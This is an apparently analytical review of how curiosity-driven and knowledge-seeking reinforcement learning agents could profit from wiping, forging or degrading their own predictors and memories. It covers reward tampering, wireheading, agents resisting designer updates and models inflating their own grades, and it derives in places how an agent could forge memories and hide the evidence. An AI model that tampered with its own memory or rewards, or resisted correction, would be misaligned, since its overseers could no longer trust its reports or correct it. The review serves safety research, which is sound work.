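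If that remark were true in general, a surprise seeker would have a reason to keep its predictor working well. But Ring and Orseau assume that a modified agent loses its view of the world along with its mind, and receives a constant, predictable input of 0. Their argument doesn't cover a partial wipe, in which the agent keeps its goal, its senses and its ability to plan, and loses only what it has learned. Such an agent can still be surprised, because surprise requires definite predictions but not good ones. After deleting its map, the robot has to guess whether each of the forty rooms has a desk, gets about twenty wrong and earns about twenty points.

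Their equations don't lead to this result, because the agent never loses its history. Even a program that has replaced the original receives the complete record of past actions and observations. The beliefs of an ideal agent of this kind follow from that record and a fixed prior, so it would lose no knowledge by changing its code and then restoring it. The equations also evaluate the future with the agent's present utility function. That choice matters for self-modifying agents generally, which are the subject of *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016).

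### When the environment rewrites the agent's memory

A year later, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring reversed their assumption, keeping the agent's code safe and making its history editable. The agent has no private memory. At each step the environment gives it what is supposed to be its complete history, and the agent accepts this as accurate.

An agent that always acts the same way in the same circumstances can sometimes detect that its stored history has been altered. It can use the stored observations to work out what it would have done at each point, then compare this with the stored actions. A mismatch proves that something has changed the history. But a shortened history can pass this test, because the entries that remain are genuine.

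Orseau and Ring prove this with a simple construction. The environment lets the memory grow by, say, ten entries, cuts it back by five, changes the last remaining observation, and starts again. The agent has not yet acted on the changed observation, so no action is inconsistent with it. After 1,000 steps the environment has tampered with the memory 100 times and the agent remembers about 500 steps, all of which look right. This works against any agent with a fixed policy, whatever its goal, including the knowledge seeker.

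A clock that the environment cannot alter reveals that entries are missing, since 500 entries do not match 1,000 ticks. The environment then has to replace the entries it removes with invented ones, including actions that the agent would really have taken. It can do this to a prediction seeker. Orseau and Ring describe one environment that always outputs 0 and another that always outputs 1. In either, the prediction seeker soon settles into behaviour that a program can compute. A third environment can therefore prepare two convincing false histories, one with outputs of 0 and one with outputs of 1, and switch between them at every step forever. The reward seeker can be deceived in the same way because in some environments it stops exploring and becomes predictable.

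The knowledge seeker is harder to fool. If the environment could always predict the agent's next action, two worlds could respond identically to that action and differently to another. The agent would never try the other action, so it would never find out which world it was in. This would contradict the optimality result that *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proved for agents that aim to explore their whole world. The environment must therefore fail to predict the agent at some point, and Orseau and Ring conclude that with a trusted clock, the environment can pass off only a finite number of changes as genuine.

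This protection is weaker than it seems, because the argument sets no limit on the number of changes, and a single change could replace the entire history. The argument also has an acknowledged gap. An environment might be able to turn the true history into a false but consistent one by mechanically changing its symbols, without predicting anything. Swapping every 0 and 1 would not work, because the agent's first action is always the same, but the argument does not rule out other changes of this kind.

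Memory loss can also trap a deterministic agent in repeating the same action. Orseau and Ring construct an environment that gives the agent the same memory at the second and third steps, then gives no reward as long as the agent repeats its second action. A deterministic agent always does the same thing given the same memory, so it repeats that action forever and earns nothing. An agent that chooses between two actions by flipping a coin averages half the maximum reward. This suggests that a deterministic curious agent will wipe its memory again if a wipe restores exactly the state in which it decided to wipe and the world looks the same.

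It is difficult to design an agent that knows its memory may be false. Such an agent doesn't know what has happened to it, or even how many steps have passed, so it has to estimate how likely each possible world would be to produce its present memory. Orseau and Ring propose a formula that adds up the ways each world could have produced that memory, giving more weight to earlier steps, but they suspect there may be no uniquely correct way to assign these probabilities.

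### Would a knowledge seeker tamper with its own memory?

In that work, all the changes come from accidents or an adversary. Orseau and Ring do not ask whether an agent would want its memory changed. The answer below is derived from their utility formula, and neither of them has published it.

Suppose a knowledge seeker can edit its stored history, knows that it can, and calculates its utility from whatever the store then contains. Erasing entries lowers its utility, because a shorter history is compatible with more worlds and so has a higher probability. If the robot has seen all forty rooms and forgets twenty of them, the probability of its history rises from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻²⁰. If it forgets everything, its utility falls to −1, the worst possible value. A second tour would only restore the utility it had before the wipe. The formula therefore passes the cycle check, and an agent following it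 has no reason to delete its map.

The agent can raise its utility by adding false entries to its memory. If its prior covers every computable world and it records 1,000 bits of random static as though it had observed them in the building, the probability of its history falls to roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, because no short program produces those bits. Touring the whole building and recording it accurately lowers the probability only to 2⁻⁴⁰. An agent with a narrower prior can do still better by recording something that all of its hypotheses exclude, such as that room 7 both has a desk and doesn't. That history has probability zero, which gives the highest possible utility.

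The knowledge seeker could not gain this way from the delusion box because its history includes the programs it sends to the box, so it should expect the film they produce. But its history would not explain an entry written straight into memory. The agent could also combine the two methods by playing itself a long random film and then deleting the evidence that it had composed the film.

The knowledge seeker's unpredictability does not help here either. An outside forger has to guess what the agent would have done, but the agent can run its own policy on the invented observations and record the matching actions, so the result would pass the consistency test.

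The agent has little to gain from the edit, because utility never rises above zero and after forty rooms it is already within a trillionth of that limit. Even a slight risk that the edit would go wrong could outweigh the gain. The gain is much larger if the designer instead uses total surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability. Touring the rooms without the edit is then worth 40 bits, while the static is worth about 1,000.

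### Seeking information instead of improbable observations

The 2011 agent has a fault even if nobody alters its memory. Any unpredictable observation lowers the probability of its history, even if the observation reveals nothing. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the agent works only in deterministic worlds, where a surprise always means that some hypothesis was wrong. In a world with real randomness, it might stare at a detuned television forever, and he thought one could well call this self-delusion.

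*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaces an earlier knowledge-seeking agent with the Kullback–Leibler knowledge-seeking agent (KL-KSA), which seeks information gain. The paper shows that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take.

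*AIXIjs* defines KL-KSA's utility as the entropy of the agent's beliefs before an observation minus the entropy afterwards. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and an agent undecided between two equally likely hypotheses has one bit of it. Suppose the robot can look into an unvisited room or at a screen showing one of 1,024 equally likely images of static. Looking into the room settles which of two equally likely hypotheses about the building is true, so it is worth one bit. An image of static carries ten bits of surprise, but every hypothesis about the building gives it the same probability, so seeing it doesn't change the robot's beliefs and is worth nothing. An agent that seeks surprise would choose the screen, which offers ten bits of surprise to the room's one, while KL-KSA would choose the room.

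*AIXIjs* compares KL-KSA with two entropy seekers, which prefer observations to which their model assigns low probability. For an observation with probability ξ, the Square agent's utility is −ξ and the Shannon agent's is −log ξ. In one demonstration, a tile next to the starting point produces random observations. Both entropy seekers stay on the tile and stop exploring, while KL-KSA ignores it and explores as usual.

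A second comparison has no deliberate trap. The agents move around a ten-by-ten maze with one dispenser that gives a reward at random three-quarters of the time. An agent can tell the dispenser from an empty tile only by these rewards. Each agent had 50 runs of 200 steps with each of two world models. In one model the agent has to learn about every tile separately, while in the other it already knows the maze except for the dispenser's location. The table gives the average share of reachable tiles that each agent visited, with the standard deviation.

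| Agent | Learns about each tile separately | Knows all but the dispenser's location |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 98.8% ± 0.9 | 77.2% ± 20.6 |
| Square | 86.9% ± 7.8 | 66.2% ± 27.4 |
| Shannon | 72.7% ± 10.0 | 65.9% ± 29.6 |

With the second model, the dispenser's location is the only thing left to learn. Once KL-KSA finds it, no action has any further value to the agent, so it wanders at random, which accounts for some of the tiles it visits. The entropy seekers stay on the dispenser because its rewards are the only remaining source of noise. The gap between the two entropy seekers in the first column is probably due more to planning than to curiosity. The Shannon agent's utility has no upper limit, which interferes with the planning algorithm and leads the agent to seek ever less likely events.

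With the second model, both entropy seekers collected more reward than an agent built to maximise reward, and this result remains unexplained. *AIXIjs* mentions a bug in the planner as a possible but implausible cause. The differences in the second column are small compared with the variation between runs. The evidence against entropy seeking comes mainly from the noise trap and the first column.

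Aslanides, Leike and Hutter follow one KL-KSA run in more detail in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, the conference version of this work. The agent found the dispenser early and ignored the reward, and by step 440 it had covered over 90% of the maze. It was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited. Its confidence that a tile is empty after n visits is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the same rule as in the room that always shows A. This never reaches 1, so the agent can always learn a little more from another visit.

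None of these experiments gave a knowledge seeker an action that changed its memory or beliefs, so they show how it responds to noise but not how it would respond to a chance to forget. The definition does allow a prediction, because a difference in entropy can be negative, unlike the divergence that measured information gain in the one-symbol room. An agent expects the same gain from an observation by either measure, but the two give very different results when its memory is wiped. The robot starts with 40 bits of uncertainty about its building and earns a reward of 40 by touring it. Deleting the map then reduces its total reward by 40, and a second tour only restores what it lost.

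That holds as long as the program subtracts the rise in entropy from the agent's reward, instead of measuring afresh after the wipe. The agent could also still forge memories. Random static would no longer help, since it doesn't favour any hypothesis over another. The best false memory for KL-KSA is a detailed and consistent record that fits just one arrangement of desks. Because the formula doesn't depend on whether the record is true, writing it down would bring the robot's entropy to zero and earn it all 40 bits before it visited any rooms.

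## Deciding which model judges the agent's future

A planning agent imagines what it might observe and assigns each possibility a value. If its reward is novelty, that value depends on a predictor, which could be the one the agent has while planning or the one it will have when the observation arrives. Suppose the robot has mapped all forty rooms and is considering whether to delete its map. The rooms are worth forty points if their novelty is measured with the predictor it will have after the deletion, but nothing if it is measured with the current predictor, because they are already familiar. Both calculations use the same reward formula, so the designer must choose the predictor as well as the formula.

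### Three ways to value a change to oneself

In 2016, Everitt and colleagues analysed self-modifying agents. Each action affects the world and also sets either the agent's next policy or its next utility function. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent scores every future moment with its present utility function, but assumes that modifying itself won't change how it chooses actions. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts how its modified self will actually behave.

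In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1. The hedonistic agent makes the change because every later moment will then get that score. The realistic agent doesn't, because it still counts wins and can foresee that its altered self would play worse. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might damage itself by accident.

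These proofs cover changes to the agent's policy or utility function but assume its beliefs stay fixed, so applying them to a predictor wipe extends them. The extension is small if the predictor only computes rewards, as in random network distillation, because a wipe then in effect changes the utility function. If the agent also plans with the predictor, a wipe changes its later behaviour too.

Suppose the robot has mapped thirty of the forty rooms and has twenty steps left. At each step it can wipe its map or enter any room it has not yet entered during those twenty steps. If it keeps the map, it goes to the ten unmapped rooms first and earns ten points. If it wipes the map first, it can no longer tell which rooms were unmapped, so it enters nineteen rooms at random. On average, the old map lacked 4.75 of those nineteen.

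| How the robot values its future | Keeps the map | Wipes the map |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 19 |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | 10 | 4.75 |

Only the hedonistic robot has a reason to wipe. The ignorant robot expects to go straight to the ten unmapped rooms whether or not it wipes, because it doesn't foresee forgetting which rooms those are.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every policy it later gives itself will do equally well by its original utility function. The proof requires exact optimisation. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) considers an agent whose choices can fall short of the best discounted total by up to a small amount ε. Discounting makes distant losses look small, so this agent may accept a change that does great harm much later.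 A wipe could easily do such harm, for example if the robot erases a wing from its model that it won't need until next year. From step t onwards, the agent can lose up to ε/γ^(t−1), where γ is the discount factor, capped at everything it could still gain. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the worst case reaches total loss after about 920 steps, though most such agents might do far better. Tětek and colleagues also show that perfect optimisers with slightly wrong beliefs, utilities or discount factors don't deteriorate in this way.

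### Rewards computed from the agent's beliefs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to the case of a wipe, because it lets the agent's predictive model change. It examines rewards computed from the agent's belief state, which is its summary of what it has observed so far. A different model might turn the same observations into a different belief state, so in this design the agent plans with the belief states that its present model would produce. The designer then decides whether the agent should consider or ignore how a changed model would affect its later actions.

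To compare the two, they draw causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and the agent's decisions and rewards have their own symbols. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Even when there is such a chain, the agent may not have a reason to influence it.

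If an agent considers later changes to its model, it plans as if its present action affects its next model, which in turn affects its next action. That action affects the state of the world, which determines the belief state its present model would form and therefore the reward. Such an agent may therefore try to preserve its model. An agent that ignores later changes plans as if its present model will choose every later action. Because its plan gives the next model no effect on the next action, the agent has no goal of influencing its model.

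That conclusion holds only if the reward function stays fixed and the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the robot's owners move it to a new building whenever they see that its map is empty, the map isn't private, and the robot can reach new rooms by wiping it.

The two designs correspond to the realistic and ignorant agents of 2016. Ignorance looked like a defect in the 2016 work, but in the 2021 paper it is an option with an advantage, since an agent that ignores later changes doesn't resist when its designers update it. But it also has no reason to protect its predictor from being accidentally wiped. An agent that considers later changes would protect its predictor, but might also resist improvements.

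In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues warn that the reward function may decode the belief state incorrectly. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour after a switch to the second. Even if the model doesn't change, an agent may seek out belief states that the reward function decodes incorrectly. This is a serious risk for novelty rewards, because confusion can resemble discovery. If the reward depends on how much the belief state changes, the robot could earn reward by spinning until it loses its bearings, and earn more by finding them again.

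The paper also leaves intrinsic objectives, which include novelty rewards, to future work. Its examples use tasks in the outside world, such as moving diamonds to a goal area.

### Hibbard's utilities about the world

The idea of basing rewards on beliefs comes from Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which offered it as a solution to the delusion box. His agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from the state of that model. He compares this to caring about his dogs while they are out of sight. He judges their happiness from his belief that they are resting in the kitchen, and he would avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they really were.

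In one of his two worked examples, a switch holds its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next position, and it can replace its view of the switch with an image of its choice. If it watches the real switch, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average reward of 0.875 per step. If it watches the image, it averages 0.5, so it does not replace its view.

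More generally, Hibbard argues that his agent earns more utility by estimating the world more accurately, which requires it to keep observing. He acknowledges that he shows this by example and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The motive to observe also disappears in a deterministic world once the agent has an accurate model. Finally, the designer has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, using terms that will match something in that model.

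Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, uses the same reasoning to explain why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. He uses his model of the world to predict that his future self would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he judges that outcome by his current values. He concedes that this approach needs an accurate model, but notes that an agent without one has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

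Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that the argument has a gap, because some utility functions may directly endorse self-delusion. Surprise comes close to being one, since a more accurate estimate of the world lowers it, while raising Hibbard's utility. In the switch example, an agent that knows the four-step rhythm is surprised only on every fourth step, for an average of 0.25 bits per step. If it forgot the rhythm and remembered only how often the switch moves, its average surprise would rise to 0.54 bits, though it would guess correctly as often as before, 87.5% of the time. So if the agent's future predictor computes the reward, the agent more than doubles its surprise by forgetting the rhythm.

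### How a fixed model removes boredom

Using today's predictor removes the motive to forget, but it causes a problem that Hibbard's agent doesn't have. Hibbard can go on caring about his dogs for as long as they live, but a novelty reward is meant to fall as the agent learns. In the room that always shows A, an untrained predictor that never changes gives the agent 1 bit for every A, however many it has seen, so the agent has no reason to leave.

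At each step, the 2021 designs plan with the current predictor held fixed, which works better. The robot enters a room expecting a point for every step there, because its current map doesn't include the room. After one step, the map includes the room, so the robot makes a new plan and leaves.

But if the robot considers how its later self will act, it can foresee this change and may try to prevent it. Suppose again that it has twenty steps left and ten unmapped rooms, but can now enter a room more than once. If it goes on mapping, it will see all ten rooms in ten steps and then wander at random. Judged by today's map, which is missing a quarter of the building, the first ten steps earn ten points and the wandering earns about 2.5 more, for a total of about 12.5. If it instead uses one step to switch off its mapping, it can sit in an unmapped room for the other nineteen and score nineteen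 points. It therefore stops learning and, although it has forgotten nothing, ends up with a worse model than it would otherwise have had.

Everitt and Hutter describe the general form of this problem. If learning would change an agent's utility function and the agent wants its future selves to keep its current one, it will try to avoid learning and, in the extreme case, remove its ability to learn. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues listed this as a fault of realistic agents and added that they may also turn into agents that don't explore.

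A robot that ignores its later self avoids this problem. It expects a point per step whether or not mapping is on, so it has no reason to spend a step switching mapping off. It still gets bored as the map fills up, but it can't plan for that boredom because it expects any unmapped room to supply novelty indefinitely. A single unmapped room nearby therefore looks at least as good as a distant corridor with ten.

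### Judging by what honest learning would produce

The designer could instead fix the way the predictor learns and let its contents change. Let L be a learning procedure that turns any history into a predictor, and let h(<t) be everything the agent really observed before step t. The reward for the observation o(t) is then its surprise to the predictor that L would produce from that history:

reward(t) = −log₂ P(o(t)), where P comes from the predictor L(h(<t)).

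L never changes, but the predictor it outputs does as the history grows, so the agent gets less reward for the twentieth A than for the first. A wipe damages the agent's own predictor but not the one L outputs. If the robot deletes its map and tours the rooms again, the honestly trained predictor still contains all forty rooms, so the second tour earns nothing.

This reward is a fixed function of the history, as the result about realistic agents requires. The knowledge seeker's utility has the same form, because it depends on a fixed prior and a growing history. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that any utility function based on a learned model must depend on the entire history, because the model does. Hibbard also argues that an agent can judge a change to its goals by predicting its effects, but can't use its present predictor to show that a different one would be more accurate,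 so it has to learn a better predictor from its past.

As with learning progress, this approach requires that the agent be unable to tamper with the history. L must also retain what it has learned, which ordinary neural-network training may fail to do. Training on the whole history in shuffled order should reduce the forgetting, but it takes more computation as the history grows. To plan well, the agent also has to estimate how L would update the predictor in each future it imagines.

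Honest learning doesn't stop the robot from blinding itself to gain surprise, because once its door-number sensor is disabled, even a perfect learner has to guess which room comes next. Preventing this would require giving the predictor the readings an intact sensor would have given, which means adding a second sensor that the robot can't disable. The formula also doesn't stop the agent from watching static, although rewarding information gain instead of surprise could.

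Everitt and colleagues describe a related design in the 2021 paper. Their agent uses the reward function that its users would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The same approach would fail for a novelty reward, because the predictor would learn only from what the agent would have seen under the safe policy, so the agent's own discoveries would never become familiar. The honest predictor has to keep the agent's actual observations and leave out only the tampering. It also avoids a difficulty in their design, where the agent has to learn how its users would have behaved in circumstances that never arose, because L is a program that the designer can run on the recorded history.

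Another option is to let the future predictor determine the reward and restrict what the agent can do to that predictor. Everitt and Hutter take this approach with an agent that learns its utility function from rewards. They allow only actions that don't bias the evidence the agent will learn from, and prove that it then has no incentive to wirehead. Both the proof and their test in a toy world with twenty states cover only a single action. For a novelty reward, the equivalent rule would let actions change the predictor only by supplying observations. That would rule out the delete command but not a month in the east wing, which damages the predictor entirely through observations.

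### Whether trained policies respond to these incentives

The argument so far concerns agents that predict the effects of changing themselves, which many curiosity agents don't do. A trained policy may simply map observations to actions, without representing its predictor or what would happen if the predictor got worse. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues noted that standard algorithms such as Q-learning and SARSA don't modify their policies in the paper's sense, because the rule from history to action stays fixed even as their actions in a given situation change with experience. According to the 2021 paper, the reinforcement learning agents of that time also mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. On this view, an ordinary curiosity agent might forget, but not in order to get more reward.

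But training can reinforce the behaviour even if the agent doesn't understand the incentive. The program usually computes each novelty reward with the predictor as it stands when the observation arrives, and training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Suppose the robot happens to spend a long time in the east wing. Its network gets worse at predicting the west wing, so the robot gets more reward than usual when it returns, and training makes the next long stay more likely. The robot comes to act as the hedonistic agent would, although nothing in the system has compared a good predictor with a bad one. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues remark that "competence often precedes comprehension", and leave open whether pursuing such goals takes advanced causal reasoning.

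Africa and Ting provide some evidence that simple training is enough to produce a related kind of wireheading. They used REINFORCE, an algorithm that involves no planning and makes outputs more likely when they earn more than the recent average. In the summarising task, the models' grades for their own work exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 when those grades set the reward, and by about 0.55 when an outside measure set it. Tying reward to the grades therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. One of the two models reached 0.75 accuracy in arithmetic while still inflating its grades, so learning the task didn't prevent the inflation.

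Forgetting should be harder to reinforce than grade inflation, because a model that inflates its grade receives the reward in the same round. The robot must stay away long enough for its predictor to get worse, then return and collect the reward over many steps. An algorithm that gives little weight to distant rewards may never connect the return with staying away. It could learn to use a delete command much more easily, because forty new rooms follow immediately, but the policy must first try the command before training can reinforce it.

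The choice of algorithm may also matter. The 2021 paper suggests that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent takes next, may naturally account for later changes in the agent's behaviour. Q-learning, which assumes the best available next action, may naturally ignore them. Neither algorithm helps if each stored reward comes from the predictor in place at the time, because both then learn from data in which the same room earned more after a wipe.

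A designer could address this by recomputing the stored rewards with the current predictor before each training update. The same room would then earn the same reward before and after the wipe, which removes this reason for training to favour the wipe. The reward would still fall as the predictor learned. But recomputing works only if the data in an update include observations from both before and after the wipe, and slow forgetting may take longer than the period the stored data cover.

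## Recognising forgetting in trained curiosity systems

An agent can profit from slow forgetting only if its predictor forgets enough to change the reward. Researchers have been measuring such forgetting in video games and small grid worlds since 2019. Most of the measurements concern random network distillation.

### How random network distillation produces a reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two neural networks. The first, called the target, has random parameters that never change, so it turns a given screen into the same meaningless list of numbers every time. The second, the predictor, trains on the screens the agent visits and learns to output the same list. The reward for a screen x is the squared distance between the two outputs,

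reward(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²,

where f is the target and f̂ is the predictor. The error should be large for a screen unlike anything the predictor has trained on, and should shrink as the agent keeps seeing that screen.

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, agents with this bonus averaged 8,152 points. The same learning algorithm without the bonus averaged 2,497, and an average human player scores 4,753.

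Burda and colleagues expected the reward to disappear over time. They tested whether the error tracks novelty by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with varying numbers of one other digit. The more examples of the other digit they included, the lower the error on new images of it. But they mixed the two digits together in the training data, so the test did not measure what happens to the error after the predictor moves on to other data. An agent's predictor moves on all the time, because it trains on whatever the agent is currently visiting.

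### A familiar screen whose reward kept rising

In Hwang and colleagues' James Bond runs, the novelty reward for the opening screen rose, although such rewards are usually assumed only to fall. The player moves in one direction and can't go back, so the agent sees the opening only once per episode. As the agent gets better at surviving, its episodes get longer and it sees the opening less often.

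To test this explanation, Hwang and colleagues varied the length of the episodes on their ten-by-ten grid. Each square's observation was its own random list of 32 numbers, and the predictor trained on one observation at a time for a million steps. The error for the starting square rose without resets but fell when the agent returned to the start every 200 steps. It also rose when each episode was ten steps longer than the last, even though the agent kept returning there.

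The third result is less surprising given how often the predictor sees the starting square. With 200-step episodes, it sees the square 5,000 times in a million steps. When episodes keep getting longer, it sees the square only about 450 times, and by the end nearly 4,500 steps pass between sightings. So resetting the environment prevents forgetting only if it happens often enough.

A reward can rise without any forgetting. The original program divides each reward by a running estimate of how much the agent's total novelty rewards vary. If errors shrink elsewhere, that estimate falls, and a screen whose error hasn't changed earns a larger reward. The program also rescales each screen using running averages, so both networks can receive a slightly different input for the same screen later in training. Anyone repeating the James Bond measurement should record the raw error with these adjustments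 frozen. The grid is less affected because the agent moves at random among the same hundred observations throughout.

### The reward for dying

Hwang and colleagues also recorded an episode played by an agent that had trained on 20 million frames of James Bond, and picked out the moments when a missile, enemy or obstacle was about to kill it. They then computed the reward for the same moments with the predictors saved after 20, 60 and 100 million frames of training.

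At each of these moments, the predictor from 60 million frames gave a lower reward than the one from 20 million. By 100 million frames the rewards had risen again. The predictors were all given the same frames, so a change in the agent's behaviour can't explain the rise. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the agent was spending more time in the ocean by then, where the background is different and there are new enemies such as frogmen and small submarines.

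They think a high reward at these moments misguides the agent into dying. The recording can't show whether it did, because the agent in it came from an early stage of training and never received the later rewards. The danger could be greater if the program counts novelty rewards across deaths, as Burda and colleagues recommend, because an agent that dies then also gets credit for the opening screen of the next game. Burda's earlier agents avoided death because the start of the game was familiar, but in James Bond the predictor forgets the start.

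Agents can also seek out danger without having forgotten anything. Once Burda and colleagues' agents had collected all the points they could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or walked between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. An observer who sees an agent return to danger therefore can't tell whether its predictor has forgotten the danger or never learned it well.

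### Why losing 0.1% of a count does so much damage

To vary the amount of forgetting directly, Hwang and colleagues replaced the predictor with a visit counter that leaks. The task was a maze of six rooms in which the agent has 120 steps to open the doors and reach a goal, for a reward of at most 1. For each view N is the count, and the bonus is 1/√N. At every update the program changes N to

γN + b,

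where b is 1 if the agent has just seen that view and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1 the counter is an ordinary one. With γ = 0.999 every count loses 0.1% of its value per update.

Agents with the ordinary counter reached an average return of about 0.6 within 10 million steps, while agents with no bonus never learned the task. Agents with γ = 0.9995 did worse than those with the ordinary counter, and agents with γ = 0.999 earned almost no reward. Each setting had three runs.

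A loss of 0.1% per update compounds. If the agent stays away from a view, the count halves in about 693 updates, or about 1,386 with γ = 0.9995. At the 0.1% rate, a count of 1,000 drops to 0.045 after 10,000 updates, and the next visit earns 0.98, almost as much as a first visit.

The leak also keeps the bonus from fading to zero, even in places the agent never leaves. With γ = 0.999, no count can exceed 1,000, so the bonus never drops below 0.032. Over 120 steps, that adds up to at least 3.8 before any scaling the program applies, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. Agents may have failed because familiar views became rewarding again, or because the bonus never stopped competing with the task reward. The second problem is the persistent bonus that *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* warns against. Giving an ordinary counter the same minimum bonus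 would separate the two explanations.

The leaking counter also rewards an agent for acting in ways that make it forget. Suppose an agent tours 100 views in a fixed order. Each count decays for 100 updates between visits, and the bonus settles at √(1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), or about 0.31 per step. An agent that stays at one view gets only 0.032 per step. With an ordinary counter, both bonuses would approach zero. The leaking formula therefore favours touring over staying at one view, but Hwang and colleagues report only how well the agents did the task, not whether any of them learned to tour.

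The 0.1% figure doesn't apply to neural networks. The counter forgets everything at the same rate, whereas a network forgets some things faster than others, depending on what it trains on next and how similar that is to what it learned before.

### Giving each place its own predictor

Hwang and colleagues' remedy, FARCuriosity, divides the world among many small predictors so that training in one place doesn't overwrite what the agent learned in another. When the current predictor's error rises to more than ten times its recent average, FARCuriosity stores that predictor with the observation that caused the jump and starts a new one. If the agent later meets an observation that closely matches a stored one, FARCuriosity brings back its predictor. It stores up to 800 predictors and discards the least recently used when it runs out of room.

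In James Bond, the reward for the opening screen rose briefly and then stayed almost level. The table lists average scores after 100 million frames for seven of the sixteen games tested. Visual variety is how much each pixel changes on average during play.

| Game | Visual variety | No bonus | Random network distillation | FARCuriosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 30.4 | 3,061 | 2,946 | 13,073 |
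| River Raid | 30.4 | 9,861 | 11,659 | 15,924 |
| Frostbite | 10.5 | 1,445 | 2,282 | 9,392 |
| Freeway | 7.2 | 29.0 | 21.3 | 25.1 |
| Seaquest | 5.6 | 937 | 962 | 2,219 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4.2 | 0 | 210 | 0 |
| Tennis | 1.6 | 7.8 | −5.1 | −8.0 |

In Freeway, the program never started a second predictor, so the two curiosity methods were effectively the same. Their scores still differ by 18%, which gives a rough idea of the noise. With only three runs per game, gains of that size mean little, including those in Amidar, Asteroids and Breakout. The fourfold gains in James Bond and Frostbite are much harder to attribute to chance. The Montezuma's Revenge scores are little use for judging either method, because these runs were about a twentieth as long as most of Burda and colleagues' experiments and hardly any agent scored at all.

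It is less clear that the gains come from reduced forgetting. Each new predictor starts untrained, so the agent receives a burst of reward whenever the program creates one, and these bursts may themselves lead the agent to explore new areas. Testing a version that created new predictors but never returned to old ones would help separate these effects. Hwang and colleagues didn't assess how well the program divides up the games. It created about 600 predictors for Tennis, even though only the players and the ball move.

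The remedy also gives an agent a new way to make familiar things novel. Because the store holds at most 800 predictors, an agent that triggered enough new ones could push an old one out, and the place it covered would then earn full reward again. In the game Wizard of Wor the store did fill up, though there is no sign that the agent filled it on purpose.

### Two reports from 2019

Two papers described forgetting in this kind of reward four years before Hwang and colleagues, who present themselves as the first to find it. *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* countered it by storing past observations and continuing to train the predictor on them. On a grid with no goal, this kept the error lower in areas the agent had already explored, and the average exploration score over 30 runs rose from 43.2 to 46.7. That gain is hard to interpret because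 the printed formula for the score multiplies average coverage by what appears to be its standard deviation across the four quarters of the grid, which would favour uneven exploration.

In *Never Forget*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2019) studied the intrinsic curiosity module, which predicts features of the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action. They used a nine-room map in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, where the agent earns one point for finding a vest. The agents learned the task, but after about 10 million steps their performance collapsed and the novelty reward suddenly rose. In a separate run without points, Yang and colleagues plotted the novelty reward at each location on the map. Paths the agent had already walked became highly rewarding again, and the agent returned to explore them.

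The map is better evidence than the collapse, because the network that chooses actions can also forget, and a drop in performance doesn't show which network failed. The map still leaves some doubt, because the features being predicted can change. As *CIG* (2026) explains, this module learns its features during training to keep only what the agent's actions can affect. If those features change, the prediction error for an old path can rise because the predictor has a different target, even if it has forgotten nothing. Random network distillation avoids this by fixing its target.

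Yang and colleagues attributed the forgetting to the difficulty of predicting the next screen, so they replaced that task with estimating optical flow, the movement of each part of the image between one frame and the next. Agents with this reward kept their performance for all 15 million steps, even though their curiosity networks were smaller, with 183,000 or 258,000 parameters instead of 327,000. But difficulty alone can't explain the forgetting, because a simpler version of the original module, which predicts the next screen without learning special features, didn't collapse either when the goal was relatively close. Yang and colleagues suggest that the full module explored so strongly that it overwrote more of what it had learned.

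### What newer work adds

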